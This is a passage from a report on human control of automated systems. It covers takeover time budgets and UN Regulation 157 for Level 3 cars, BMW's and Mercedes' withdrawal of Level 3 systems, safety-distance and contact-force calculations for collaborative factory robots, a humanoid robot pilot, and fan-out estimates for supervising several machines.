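In the tabulated studies, recommended time budgets for handing back control range from 5 to 15 seconds. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds, so most of a recommended budget comes after the driver's first input. Experiments commonly use seven seconds, but some researchers who tested it doubted that it was enough.

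Drivers take longer to take control when they get more warning. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites an increase in takeover time of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for each additional second of warning. If that holds, extending the warning from 7 to 10 seconds delays the takeover by 0.6 to 0.9 seconds, which still leaves the driver more than two extra seconds after taking control.

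Warning drivers too early may cause other problems. If they look up and see nothing wrong, they may treat the request to take over as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that outcomes improve and then decline as warning time increases, but their curve is a sketch with no numbers to show where it peaks. The best warning time probably varies from person to person. In one study, elderly participants preferred 45 seconds to 15.

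An adaptive time budget would give each driver a different amount of time to take over. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) develops a rule for this from what appears to be the same 57-driver experiment. Everyone avoided a crash with the fixed 7-second budget, but drivers generally wanted longer. Performance was best with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds on top of the takeover time. The rule predicts a driver's takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is more. A driver predicted to take 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds in total, and one predicted to take 5 seconds would get 10.30. On average, the rule's budgets were 13% closer than a fixed 7 seconds to the budgets drivers said they preferred.

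That is a modest gain, and nobody has yet driven with the rule. The comparison also used preferences from the same experiment. More seriously, the researchers did not vary the buffer. Every budget was 7 seconds, so drivers with a 5- to 6-second buffer were those who had taken over within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have performed well because they were skilled or the traffic was light.

The rule can also give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets 8.40. Prediction errors could easily put a driver on the wrong side of this cutoff, because the best takeover-time model in the companion paper by Liang and colleagues had a typical error of 1.12 seconds, even with questionnaire answers that no car would have.

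A fixed 10-second budget gives at least as much time as the adaptive rule to every driver with a predicted takeover time of up to 4.7 seconds. Adapting the budget would therefore mainly help very slow drivers, if the car can identify them in advance.

### What ten seconds means on the road

Mercedes-Benz gave its Level 3 drivers ten seconds to take over, according to Liang and colleagues' adaptive-budget paper, so ten seconds is a realistic budget to examine. In that time, a car travels about 167 metres at 60 km/h and about 361 metres at 130 km/h. The table shows how much of that distance is left at the driver's first input, assuming the car keeps its speed until then and the hazard is at the end of the full distance.

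| Takeover time | Distance left at 60 km/h | Distance left at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 122 m | 264 m |
| 5 seconds | 83 m | 181 m |
| 7 seconds | 50 m | 108 m |
| 9 seconds | 17 m | 36 m |

A car braking moderately, at 4 metres per second squared, needs 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 163 metres from 130 km/h. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, shortens these distances to about 17 and 82 metres.

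A driver who takes 7 seconds to take over at 60 km/h can stop gently with room to spare, but at 130 km/h must brake hard. A driver who takes 9 seconds stops almost exactly at the hazard when travelling at 60 km/h, but hits it at about 97 km/h when travelling at 130 km/h. The faster car covers a little over twice the distance in the same time, but its braking distance is nearly five times as long.

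### What the car must do if the driver does not respond

UN Regulation 157 came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to it. The regulation originally limited Level 3 systems to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

After a takeover request, which the United Nations text calls a "transition demand", the system must keep driving. It may slow down but must not stop unless the situation requires it. Within 4 seconds it must escalate the warning and, if the car is moving, add one that the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car begins a safe stop, or "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. After a severe failure, the car may begin this stop at once.

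During the safe stop, the car switches on its hazard lights and is normally meant to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach a safer stopping place, while a slower system may stop the car in its own lane. Once the car has stopped, the driver must restart the engine before using the system again.

The car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins the safe stop, but a hazard may be closer than that. For a planned event, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop beforehand on its own. At 130 km/h this takes at least 524 metres, with 361 covered during the wait and 163 while braking. At 60 km/h it takes about 201 metres. For an unplanned event, the car must ask as soon as it detects the problem and keep avoiding collisions where it can. If it has detected the obstacle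 in the worked example, its emergency braking should protect the driver who takes 9 seconds to take over. The danger is greater if neither the car nor the driver has seen the obstacle.

The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also find at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. If it doesn't, for example because the driver is asleep, it gives a warning, and then issues a takeover request if the warning has no effect within 15 seconds.

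### Alerts, other activities and the safe stop

Staged alerts give people time to prepare without startling them. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* used a 30-second sequence in a simulator to alert drivers who may have been asleep. The reclined seat moved upright, a voice asked the driver to take over, and a tone sounded every 5 seconds before becoming continuous for the last 5. The car then came to a standstill. Such a sequence requires a car that can drive itself for those 30 seconds. Drivers may also learn to ignore the first alert because they expect a louder one to follow.

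The alert has to reach the driver. A deaf driver can't hear a chime, so *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* combined visual signals with vibration patterns from nine small motors in the seat. Vibration could also help a driver wearing headphones, though a thick coat might weaken it.

Another option is to limit what the driver does while the car drives itself. Under Regulation 157, the car's own screens must stop showing a film as soon as the car asks the driver to take over. This doesn't stop the driver from using a phone or reading a book. A carmaker could forbid both, but that would take away much of what the customer paid for.

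Drivers may not be good judges of how much an activity slows them down. In the experiment behind Liang and colleagues' adaptive budgets, the memory task reduced the minimum time to collision and made people feel less safe, but it did not significantly change how much extra time they asked for. The warning time a driver chooses could therefore be too short after a demanding activity.

If all this fails, the car falls back on a safe stop, which creates its own hazard. Stopping in a traffic jam is a nuisance, but a car that stops in a live lane on a fast motorway is in the same position as the stationary Honda in San Antonio. Stopping on the hard shoulder avoids much of this danger, if the road has one and the car can reach it. Driverless taxis can call on remote staff once they have stopped, but a privately owned Level 3 car relies on the person inside.

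### What simulator studies cannot show

Most of these figures come from simulators, because researchers cannot ethically put a distracted person in a real car and drive it at an obstacle. As *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* points out, a simulator also lets them repeat the same critical situation for every driver. This makes simulators a good way to compare two alerts.

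The Delft experiment is poorly suited to measuring how many seconds a car owner needs to take back control after an hour of uneventful driving. Each request came only 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, and drivers knew that another was coming, so they had no time to become absorbed in something like a film. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) warns that real reaction times may be longer than its simulator results for this reason, and says that some participants could roughly predict when the takeover would occur.

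The participants and roads can be unrepresentative too. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024) used a straight road without traffic, and most of its participants were young college students. People in a simulator also know that a crash won't hurt them, which might make them careless. Or the novelty might make them unusually attentive, so we can't correct for these effects by adding a second or two.

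Records from customers' cars would be better evidence. Regulation 157 requires cars to store data on interactions between the system and the driver, which could show how often owners respond late and how often the car has to stop by itself. But the two best-known suppliers of such cars have stopped putting the system in new models.

### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew

Mercedes left its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, out of the revised S-Class. In February 2026, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW would drop its own system, Personal Pilot L3, from the revised 7 Series that spring. BMW confirmed the decision the next month. Commentators have offered four explanations for these decisions, some better supported than others.

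Cost is the best-documented problem with Level 3 systems. heise's *Autonomous Driving* puts the price of BMW's Level 3 option at €6,000, while BMWBLOG gives a German list price of €5,110. The Level 2 system in BMW's new iX3 costs €1,450. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said there was too little demand for the Level 3 system to be profitable. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that American Mercedes customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year. Mercedes had also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the system's laser sensors and later went bankrupt.

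Narrow operating conditions made the price harder to justify. BMW's system worked only up to 60 km/h and did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), compared with 95 km/h in Germany. For a BMW owner who spends half an hour a week in suitable traffic and keeps the car for four years, the €6,000 option costs about €58 per hour of use.

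Liability is a plausible reason for the pause but harder to assess. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* argues that responsibility for a crash may shift to the manufacturer, because the driver is allowed to look away. With Level 2, the driver remains responsible. This must affect a carmaker's calculations, but BMW publicly cited limited customer benefit and weak demand. Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* adds that BMW acknowledged the expense of meeting regulatory requirements, which is separate from the cost of paying for crashes.

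The explanation that the handover problem contributed to the withdrawal comes mainly from outside the companies. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) says that the problem was "managed rather than solved". BMW probably managed it in large part by keeping speeds low, since a driver who takes over late has a much better chance of stopping at 60 km/h than at 130. If so, the handover problem contributed to the withdrawal indirectly, by limiting the conditions in which the system could be used and the number of customers. This is an inference from the speeds, and there is no public record of takeovers to show whether BMW and Mercedes owners responded badly.

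Stellantis said in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready to deploy, but then shelved it because of cost, technical difficulty and uncertain demand, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

### The case for Level 3

Mercedes and BMW are now promoting Level 2 systems that work in more places. FleetPoint is too generous in saying that this approach avoids the handover problem by keeping the driver engaged, because Level 2 drivers also look away and may get no request to take over. A Level 3 car must at least detect when it reaches its limits, warn the driver and stop if nobody responds.

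Level 3 has a reasonable safety case, especially in slow traffic, where the car can stop quickly and a late takeover does less harm. Level 3 also gives the driver time to take over, which Level 2 does not. The case is weaker at high speed, and it depends on the car reliably detecting its limits. A Level 3 car that misses a stationary vehicle while its driver watches a film may be worse than a Level 2 car whose driver looks up now and then.

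Neither company has given up on the idea. Jacobs reports that a Mercedes spokesperson said another system, with much more benefit to customers, would come within two or three years. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW was still developing the technology in November 2026 despite weak demand.

China began official trials as the German companies were pulling back. In December 2025, its industry ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 models, a Changan limited to 50 km/h in Chongqing and an Arcfox limited to 80 km/h in Beijing. The approvals covered trials by designated operators on specified roads, so they provide little evidence of whether private buyers would pay for the feature.

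A later Mercedes system would attract more buyers if it worked at 130 km/h, in the rain and through roadworks. To give a driver ten seconds to take over at that speed, it would have to detect problems 361 metres ahead. Where it couldn't detect them that far ahead, it would have to handle them without the driver. A car that can do that reliably is close to Level 4 and has much less need for a driver who can take over.

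## Sharing a workspace with a factory robot

Unlike a car at motorway speed, a robot arm bolted to a factory floor can usually reach a safe state within a few tenths of a second by stopping. Handing over control is therefore a small part of factory safety. It is harder to make the arm slow down, stop or give way early enough to protect the assembler beside it, but rarely enough that they can still get work done.

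### How closely a person and a robot can work

In the loosest arrangement, the robot works in a separate cell behind a fence, and opening the gate stops it. A person and a robot can also use the same space at different times. For example, the arm sets a housing on a bench and withdraws before the assembler steps up to it. If they share the space at the same time, the assembler may fit cables at one end of the bench while the arm sorts screws at the other. In the closest arrangement, they work on the same part together, as when the assembler fits cables into a housing that the arm is holding.

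| Arrangement | What the person decides | How fast the robot must react |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cells | What to feed in, when to enter, when to restart | It must be still before someone coming through the gate can reach it |
| Same space, different times | When to step in and when to give the space back | It must be still before the person reaches it, and stay still until they leave |
| Same space, same time | The order and pace of their own work | It must notice an approach within about a tenth of a second and keep adjusting its speed |
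| Joint work on one part | When each step is finished, whether the result is good, sometimes where the part moves | It must respond to touch almost at once, and already be moving slowly enough for a collision to be harmless |

*From caged robots to high-fives in robotics* (Sanfilippo, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar progression and extends it to a robot that is an equal member of the team. That is a research goal that most factories don't need, since an arm can usefully hold a housing steady without being a teammate. Each step closer also reduces speed or costs money, so a sensible buyer picks the loosest arrangement that gets the job done.

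### What the 2025 standard changed

The main safety standard for factory robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for those that build them into working cells. The 2011 editions left close collaboration between people and robots largely to a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016. The new Part 2 (ISO, 2025) includes most of that document's requirements.

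The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". It calls only an application collaborative, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece, program and surroundings. A light, slow arm is harmless when it carries a box of paper tissues but not when it carries a hot metal bolt, and ISO uses a similar pair of loads to show how risk varies. A buyer who asks only for "a collaborative robot" therefore hasn't specified the parts of the application most likely to cause an injury.

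Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, Class 1 covers very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their safety controls usually need to meet only the second-lowest of five reliability grades. Nearly all industrial robots fall into Class 2, which has the usual, stricter requirements. The new edition also specifies a test for the maximum force of a Class 1 arm, according to a summary by ANSI, the American standards institute, so a maker cannot put a robot in Class 1 without testing it.

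Both parts have new cybersecurity requirements, because anyone who can change a scanner's settings over the factory network can shrink the zone that protects the assembler. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) also points to a new duty in Part 1 to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an assembler leaning across a sensor's blind spot to save a few steps. The paper describes the new Part 1 as an international document without the 2011 edition's built-in link to European directives, so a European buyer should ask which edition a supplier's declaration of conformity relies on.

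The standard is written for workplaces that are closed to the public and staffed by adults, so it does not cover an unfenced, changing field. Part 2 also excludes the hazards of a robot travelling on a mobile platform.

### Stopping, and guiding by hand

The simplest protection is to stop the robot whenever a person enters its space. A light curtain or floor-level scanner detects the person, the arm stops, and a safety controller checks that it stays still. ISO/TS 15066 listed this as one of four kinds of collaboration. The 2025 edition lists only the other three and treats "monitored standstill" as a general safety function that any robot cell can use.

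Restarting the robot needs as much care as stopping it. If someone can stand inside the cell without the sensors detecting them, the robot must not restart just because the doorway is clear. A person has to reset it from a place where they can see inside the cell. Stopping the robot whenever someone enters also reduces production when visits are frequent. If people enter twenty times an hour and each visit stops the arm for 30 seconds, the cell loses ten minutes of production every hour.

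In hand guiding, the assembler steers the arm by a handle while the motors carry the weight of the part. The handle usually has a three-position switch that lets the arm move only in the middle position, so the arm stops if the person lets go or clenches their hand in fright. Hand guiding suits heavy parts that a person must guide by eye over the last few millimetres, such as a car door going onto its hinges. It takes the person's whole attention, so it reduces physical effort more than it reduces the worker time needed.

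### Calculating a safe distance

Speed and separation monitoring lets both work at the same time. Sensors measure how far away the person is, and the robot has to keep enough distance to stop before the two can meet. Annex L of the new Part 2 makes the calculation of this distance a requirement. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula as it stood in ISO/TS 15066:

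S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap allowed between person and robot at a given moment.
- S_h is how far the person travels while the system reacts and the robot stops.
- S_r is how far the robot travels while the system reacts, before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far the robot travels while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
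- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The last three terms add up to 0.2 m.

- Person: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m
- Robot while the system reacts: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m
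- Robot while braking: 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 m
- Allowances: 0.20 m
- Total: 1.09 m

The braking distance has a factor of a half because the arm's average speed during even braking is half its starting speed. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* also simplifies by assuming even braking.

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total distance. Better brakes shorten the robot's path and also give the person less time to approach. If this arm stopped in 0.15 seconds instead of 0.3, the total would fall to about 0.78 m, and three quarters of that reduction would come from the shorter distance the person walks.

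A faster robot needs more room. In the next table, only the arm's speed changes, while the braking strength (3.3 metres per second squared), reaction time and allowances stay the same.

| Robot speed | Stopping time | Distance required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.51 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.69 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.09 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 s | 1.57 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 s | 2.12 m |

Doubling the arm's speed from 1 to 2 m/s nearly doubles the distance, which expands the circle of floor within that distance from 3.7 to 14 square metres. In a crowded hall, the faster arm may finish fewer parts because more passers-by interrupt it.

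The controller can also use the table in reverse, taking the gap measured by sensors and working out the highest speed the arm may use at that moment. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) applies the rule this way. A simpler arrangement uses two fixed zones. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot must stop when someone is in the inner field. When someone is in the outer field, its speed rises linearly with their distance, from zero at the inner edge to normal at the outer edge. With edges at 1.1 and 2.1 m, the arm would move at half its normal speed when someone stood 1.6 m away.

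*Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* explains the advantage of slowing a robot arm first instead of stopping it outright. A slower arm can stop sooner if it has to, and if somebody is only walking past, the arm slows a little but keeps working.

### Where the numbers go wrong

The formula's inputs are easy to get wrong. The standard speed for a walking person is 1.6 m/s, but *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms*, an experiment with people working beside a robot arm, also assumed a maximum of 2 m/s. Using 2 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s in the worked case would raise the distance from 1.09 to 1.25 m.

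By contrast, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed that a person moves at 0.8 m/s, because the workspace was small. It also assumed an arm speed of 0.3 m/s, a reaction time of 0.08 seconds, a stopping time of 0.15 seconds and allowances of 0.12 m. If the arm brakes at a constant rate, these values give a separation distance of about 0.35 m. That might be reasonable for someone seated at a bench, but it would be far too short for someone who trips and falls towards the arm.

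The calculation must also use the worst-case reaction time. A camera system that usually finds a person in 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes 300 must be treated as taking 300. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that functional-safety standards require validated worst-case software times and an allowance for hardware faults. In the worked case, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the required separation.

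A distance that was safe at installation may also become too short as brakes wear, loads get heavier and sensors collect dust. In a worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), weaker braking adds 0.70 m to the required distance, 60 milliseconds of extra reaction time adds about 0.16 m, and poorer sensing adds 0.10 m, raising the total from about 1.90 to 2.86 m. A person standing 2 m away, who previously had about 10 cm to spare, is now about 86 cm too close, even though the robot is running the same program. Anyone responsible for a cell should therefore measure the stopping time again at regular intervals and after fitting a heavier gripper.

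The sensors can also be too cautious. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that monitored zones often reach into walkways, and that existing systems treat a passing driverless trolley as if it were a person. They propose using thermal cameras to tell the two apart, and their cameras could detect a person up to 4 m away. Mistaking a trolley for a person wastes a few seconds, but mistaking a person in thick overalls for a trolley could injure someone, so the second error would have to be extremely rare before anyone let the robot act on the difference.

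### Limits on contact force

When a person and a robot work on the same part, there is no gap between them to monitor. Power and force limiting allows the arm to touch the person but keeps the force of the contact below a limit. Contact is "transient" when the moving arm briefly knocks a free hand aside, and "quasi-static" when the arm traps a hand against the bench. Quasi-static contact is worse because the hand cannot move away.

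ISO/TS 15066 set separate contact limits for different parts of the body, based largely on the point at which volunteers began to feel pain. For hands and fingers, it allowed 140 newtons in a trapping contact, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and twice that in a brief one. It did not allow this doubling for the face or forehead. The new Part 2 puts the contact limits in an informative annex, so they are guidance, but the distance calculation is binding.

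A force limit becomes a speed limit if the body part is treated as a spring. Stopping the arm against a spring of stiffness k with peak force F absorbs an energy of F²/2k. Setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives

v = F ÷ √(μk), where μ = (m_r × m_h) ÷ (m_r + m_h)

Here v is the highest permitted speed of contact, m_r is the effective mass of the robot and m_h that of the body part. The 2016 document gives a hand a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, so a robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg may hit a free hand at up to about 1.4 m/s. For the chest, with a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, the limit is about 0.6 m/s. The chest has a lower limit even though it is softer, because its much greater mass makes it recoil less when hit.

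These speeds assume a blunt surface. A screwdriver tip concentrates the same force on a few square millimetres, so the limits also cover pressure. Even a rounded, padded arm may need a fence if it holds a bare blade.

Lucci and colleagues combined distance monitoring with force limiting, according to Himmelsbach and colleagues. The arm kept moving slowly when the person was very close and stopped completely only on contact, which raised production efficiency.

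### Dividing the work, and dividing it again

Once the distances and forces are settled, somebody has to divide the work between the person and the robot. The usual starting point is to give the robot whatever is heavy and repetitive, and the person whatever is floppy, variable or hard to judge. For example, the assembler handles the cables, which bend differently each time, while the robot arm holds the housing because the arm does not get tired.

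Time matters as well as skill in dividing the work, because when a person and a robot work in parallel, the slower one determines the cycle time. Suppose, with invented times, that the assembler spends 30 seconds fitting cables and 10 inspecting them, while the robot spends 30 driving screws and 12 packing. The person needs 40 seconds and the robot 42, so a finished unit leaves every 42 seconds. If a trainee takes over and needs 50 seconds for the cables, the cycle grows to 60 seconds and the robot is idle for 18 of them. If the robot can inspect with a camera in 8 seconds, moving the inspection to it means both need 50 seconds.

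That reassignment would have lengthened the experienced assembler's cycle from 42 seconds to 50. So a fixed division suits a steady job, and reassignment during work helps when people, parts or faults vary. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems that reassign roles during work. It defines a role to include how an agent behaves (leading, following or assisting) as well as which steps it carries out. Such a system estimates the person's intentions and condition from signals such as speech, gestures, gaze or muscle activity, then decides who should lead at that moment based on how informative and reliable each side's input is.

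Those signals are noisy, and a robot that wrongly classifies an assembler as tired could take away work they wanted to keep. To guard against this, a factory could have the robot suggest the change and wait for approval, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

But people may not mind giving up the decision. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay et al., 2015), 24 participants fetched and assembled kits of parts with a human and a robotic teammate. The participant assigned all the tasks, the robot did, or they shared the job. The robot was better at assigning tasks, and participants preferred to let it. Looking back over the data, the researchers also found that people working with a robot tended to give themselves more than their share of the work.

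In later experiments, reported in *Computational Design of Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming That Considers Human Factors* (2017), the same group found that people had poorer situation awareness of what the team was doing when the robot made more of the scheduling decisions, a drawback also seen in automated cars. This matters little while the schedule works, but it matters more when the robot breaks down and the assembler has to work out which of six half-finished kits already have their screws.

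### What controlled studies show about productivity

Experiments suggest that a robot gets modestly more done when it adapts to the person beside it. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 20 people work with an arm that predicted their movements and planned around them, and with one that did not. With the adaptive arm, participants finished 5.6% faster and the arm was idle for 17.3% less time. The average distance between person and arm was also 15.1% greater, and participants said they felt safer. There is usually a trade-off between safety and speed in a shared workspace, so it is encouraging that both improved.

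Himmelsbach and colleagues describe two other measures that can make working with a robot more efficient. In a sorting experiment by Scalera and colleagues, a depth camera tracked the person, and the safety zones around the robot and the person grew or shrank with their speeds. This shortened the task by 10%. In an experiment by Grushko and colleagues, work gloves vibrated when the wearer's hand was in the robot's planned path, and participants worked more efficiently than without the vibration.

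These studies mostly compare one way of controlling a robot with another. A factory manager also wants to know whether the arm is more useful than a second assembler or a €200 clamp that holds the housing, and a 5.6% gain over a robot that monitors the worker less closely doesn't show this. The participants worked only briefly, in a laboratory. After a year beside the same arm, a worker may trust it more and move faster, or may have learned to lean around the scanner.

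### How often they really work together

Installed robots seem to work jointly with people much less often than the marketing suggests. In *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?*, Michaelis and colleagues (2020) interviewed nine manufacturing experts about the collaborative robots they knew. The experts said that most applications involved only simple interaction, such as a worker pressing start and stop, and that companies seldom moved the robots to new tasks.

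Nine interviews are too few to give a percentage, and they are now six years old. Sales figures can't provide one either, because they count the arms sold as collaborative but don't record how they are used. But the finding fits the economics. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* reports that collaborative robots cost from 50% to over 100% more than ordinary industrial robots, and are slower and less precise. A factory that buys them may be paying to save the floor space a fence would take up or to make installation easier, neither of which requires anyone to work on the same part as the robot.

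The label on the arm is therefore weak evidence of what people do in the cell. Someone assessing the cell can watch one shift to see whether people work with the robot or load it and walk away.

### A humanoid among the parts bins

Robots with legs or human-like hands could do tasks that used to need a person's dexterity. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced an AI model from Google DeepMind that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, used the model on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany.

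Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) describes how a humanoid robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them on trays in the order each vehicle needed. It corrected gaps by itself and succeeded 96% of the time, in what DeepMind called a pilot. Picking loose parts from a bin is hard for a conventional arm that repeats programmed movements, so this is a real advance.

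People still had work to do around the robot. Apptronik's chief executive said that the models had improved a great deal during a few weeks of additional training, which somebody had to set up and judge. Neither Infobae nor Világgazdaság's *Már a kecskeméti Mercedes-gyárban is munkába álltak az ember alakú robotok* (2026) reports who dealt with the other 4%, but on a production line someone has to supply a missing bracket. If the rate applies to single brackets and the robot handles 120 an hour, a person has to correct about five errors an hour. If a tray holds ten brackets and the errors are independent, about one tray in three has at least one error. Unless someone checks the trays, the assembler who fits the brackets will find the mistakes.

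The human role in this trial is closer to supervision and inspection than to joint work. According to Világgazdaság, the long-term aim is to move people from repetitive, physically demanding tasks to more skilled ones. How many people this frees depends largely on the last few per cent. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* quotes DeepMind director Kanishka Rao as saying this gap will be difficult to close.

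A robot's success with brackets doesn't show that it is safe near people. In DeepMind's tests, the new model safely completed 43% more tasks with people close by, according to Infobae. That is an improvement, but it doesn't provide the stopping time that the distance formula needs. UA.News reports that the model runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands. A protective stop should therefore run on a local safety controller and work even when the connection fails.

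The safe distance is harder to calculate for a robot that walks. An arm on a pedestal can cut its power and brake, but a humanoid that loses power may fall over, possibly onto a person nearby. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* explains that the stopping time depends on how the robot balances and where it is in its stride. The robot can also walk towards the person, so the calculation has to include both speeds. If the robot approached at 0.5 m/s and needed a full second to react and stop, the gap could shrink by 2.1 m, before any allowances are added. The study restricted the robot's route and speed and used the worst stopping time it measured, but still did not claim a certified distance.

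Companies still plan to use more humanoid robots. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO aims to put up to 1,000 Apollo robots in warehouses over four years if trials succeed. For now, keeping people out of areas where humanoids walk is the easiest arrangement to justify.

### Why the robot has to react by itself

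A colleague watching the arm with a finger on the emergency stop would react too slowly to replace the sensor. The distance formula in the worked case uses 0.1 seconds for the sensor, but a person needs 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and press the button. With that delay, the required distance grows from 1.09 to 4.73 m, which is too far for the assembler and the arm to share a workspace.

The assembler is no better placed to watch the robot's arm. They need to look at the cable, and after several thousand uneventful cycles they will have stopped thinking about the arm. Bainbridge's advice to rely on an automatic response to fast failures therefore applies here almost fully. But an automatic stop isn't enough if a hand is trapped under the arm, because the person then needs a way to push the arm back or release its brakes.

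Every cell still needs an emergency stop for faults that no sensor was designed to catch. But people contribute to safety mostly when the robot is not moving. They choose the tool, measure the stopping time, set the scanner's fields, and find out why workers on a particular shift keep resetting it. Because nobody has to watch each arm constantly, one worker can look after several.

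## Calculating how many robots one person can supervise

The number of machines one person can supervise depends mostly on how long each runs without help and how long the help takes. Suppose a supervisor has five machines that each run for an average of 60 minutes before stopping and needing help. A fix takes 3 minutes if the supervisor can do it from a screen, or 18 minutes, including travel, if they have to go to the machine.

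### Fan-out

The 60 minutes are the machine's neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention. The 3 or 18 minutes are the interaction time, which is how long a person needs to deal with the robot each time. While one machine runs, the supervisor is free to help others. The number of fixes that fit into that period is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, and adding the first machine gives the fan-out:

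Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

With remote fixes, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 3 + 1 = 21 machines. With fixes that need travel, it is 60 ÷ 18 + 1 = 4.3.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) traces the measure to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003 and calculates it by adding the two times and dividing by the interaction time, which gives the same result. Olsen and Wood divided a robot's activity time by its interaction time. If activity time includes the time a person spends dealing with the robot, 63 ÷ 3 is again 21. If it covers only the time when the robot works alone, as *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes it, the answers are 20 and 3.3. This difference of one robot matters far more for a fleet of four than for a fleet of twenty.

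Neglect time is easy to measure when a machine stops, but harder when its work gets gradually worse, because someone has to decide how much error is acceptable. A weeding robot that slowly drifts off its row might have a neglect time of 20 minutes if the farmer tolerates an error of 2 cm, and 50 minutes at 5 cm.

The formula also assumes that the supervisor can switch between machines without losing any time. If the supervisor needs a minute to work out where a machine is and what it was doing, the interaction time rises from 3 minutes to 4, and the fan-out falls from 21 to 16. The extra minute makes little difference when the fix takes 18 minutes.

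Most fleets have a mixture of quick and slow fixes. If one stop in five needs a visit, the average fix takes 6 minutes and the fan-out is 11. Visits to this fairly small share of stops halve the number of machines one person can supervise, so recording which stops needed a visit is useful.

Above all, the formula assumes that machines stop at regular intervals, so that none has to wait while the supervisor is busy with another. At a fan-out of 21, the supervisor has 63 minutes of fixes to do in every 63-minute cycle. This leaves no time to rest, and each machine has to stop exactly when the previous fix ends.

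### When calls overlap

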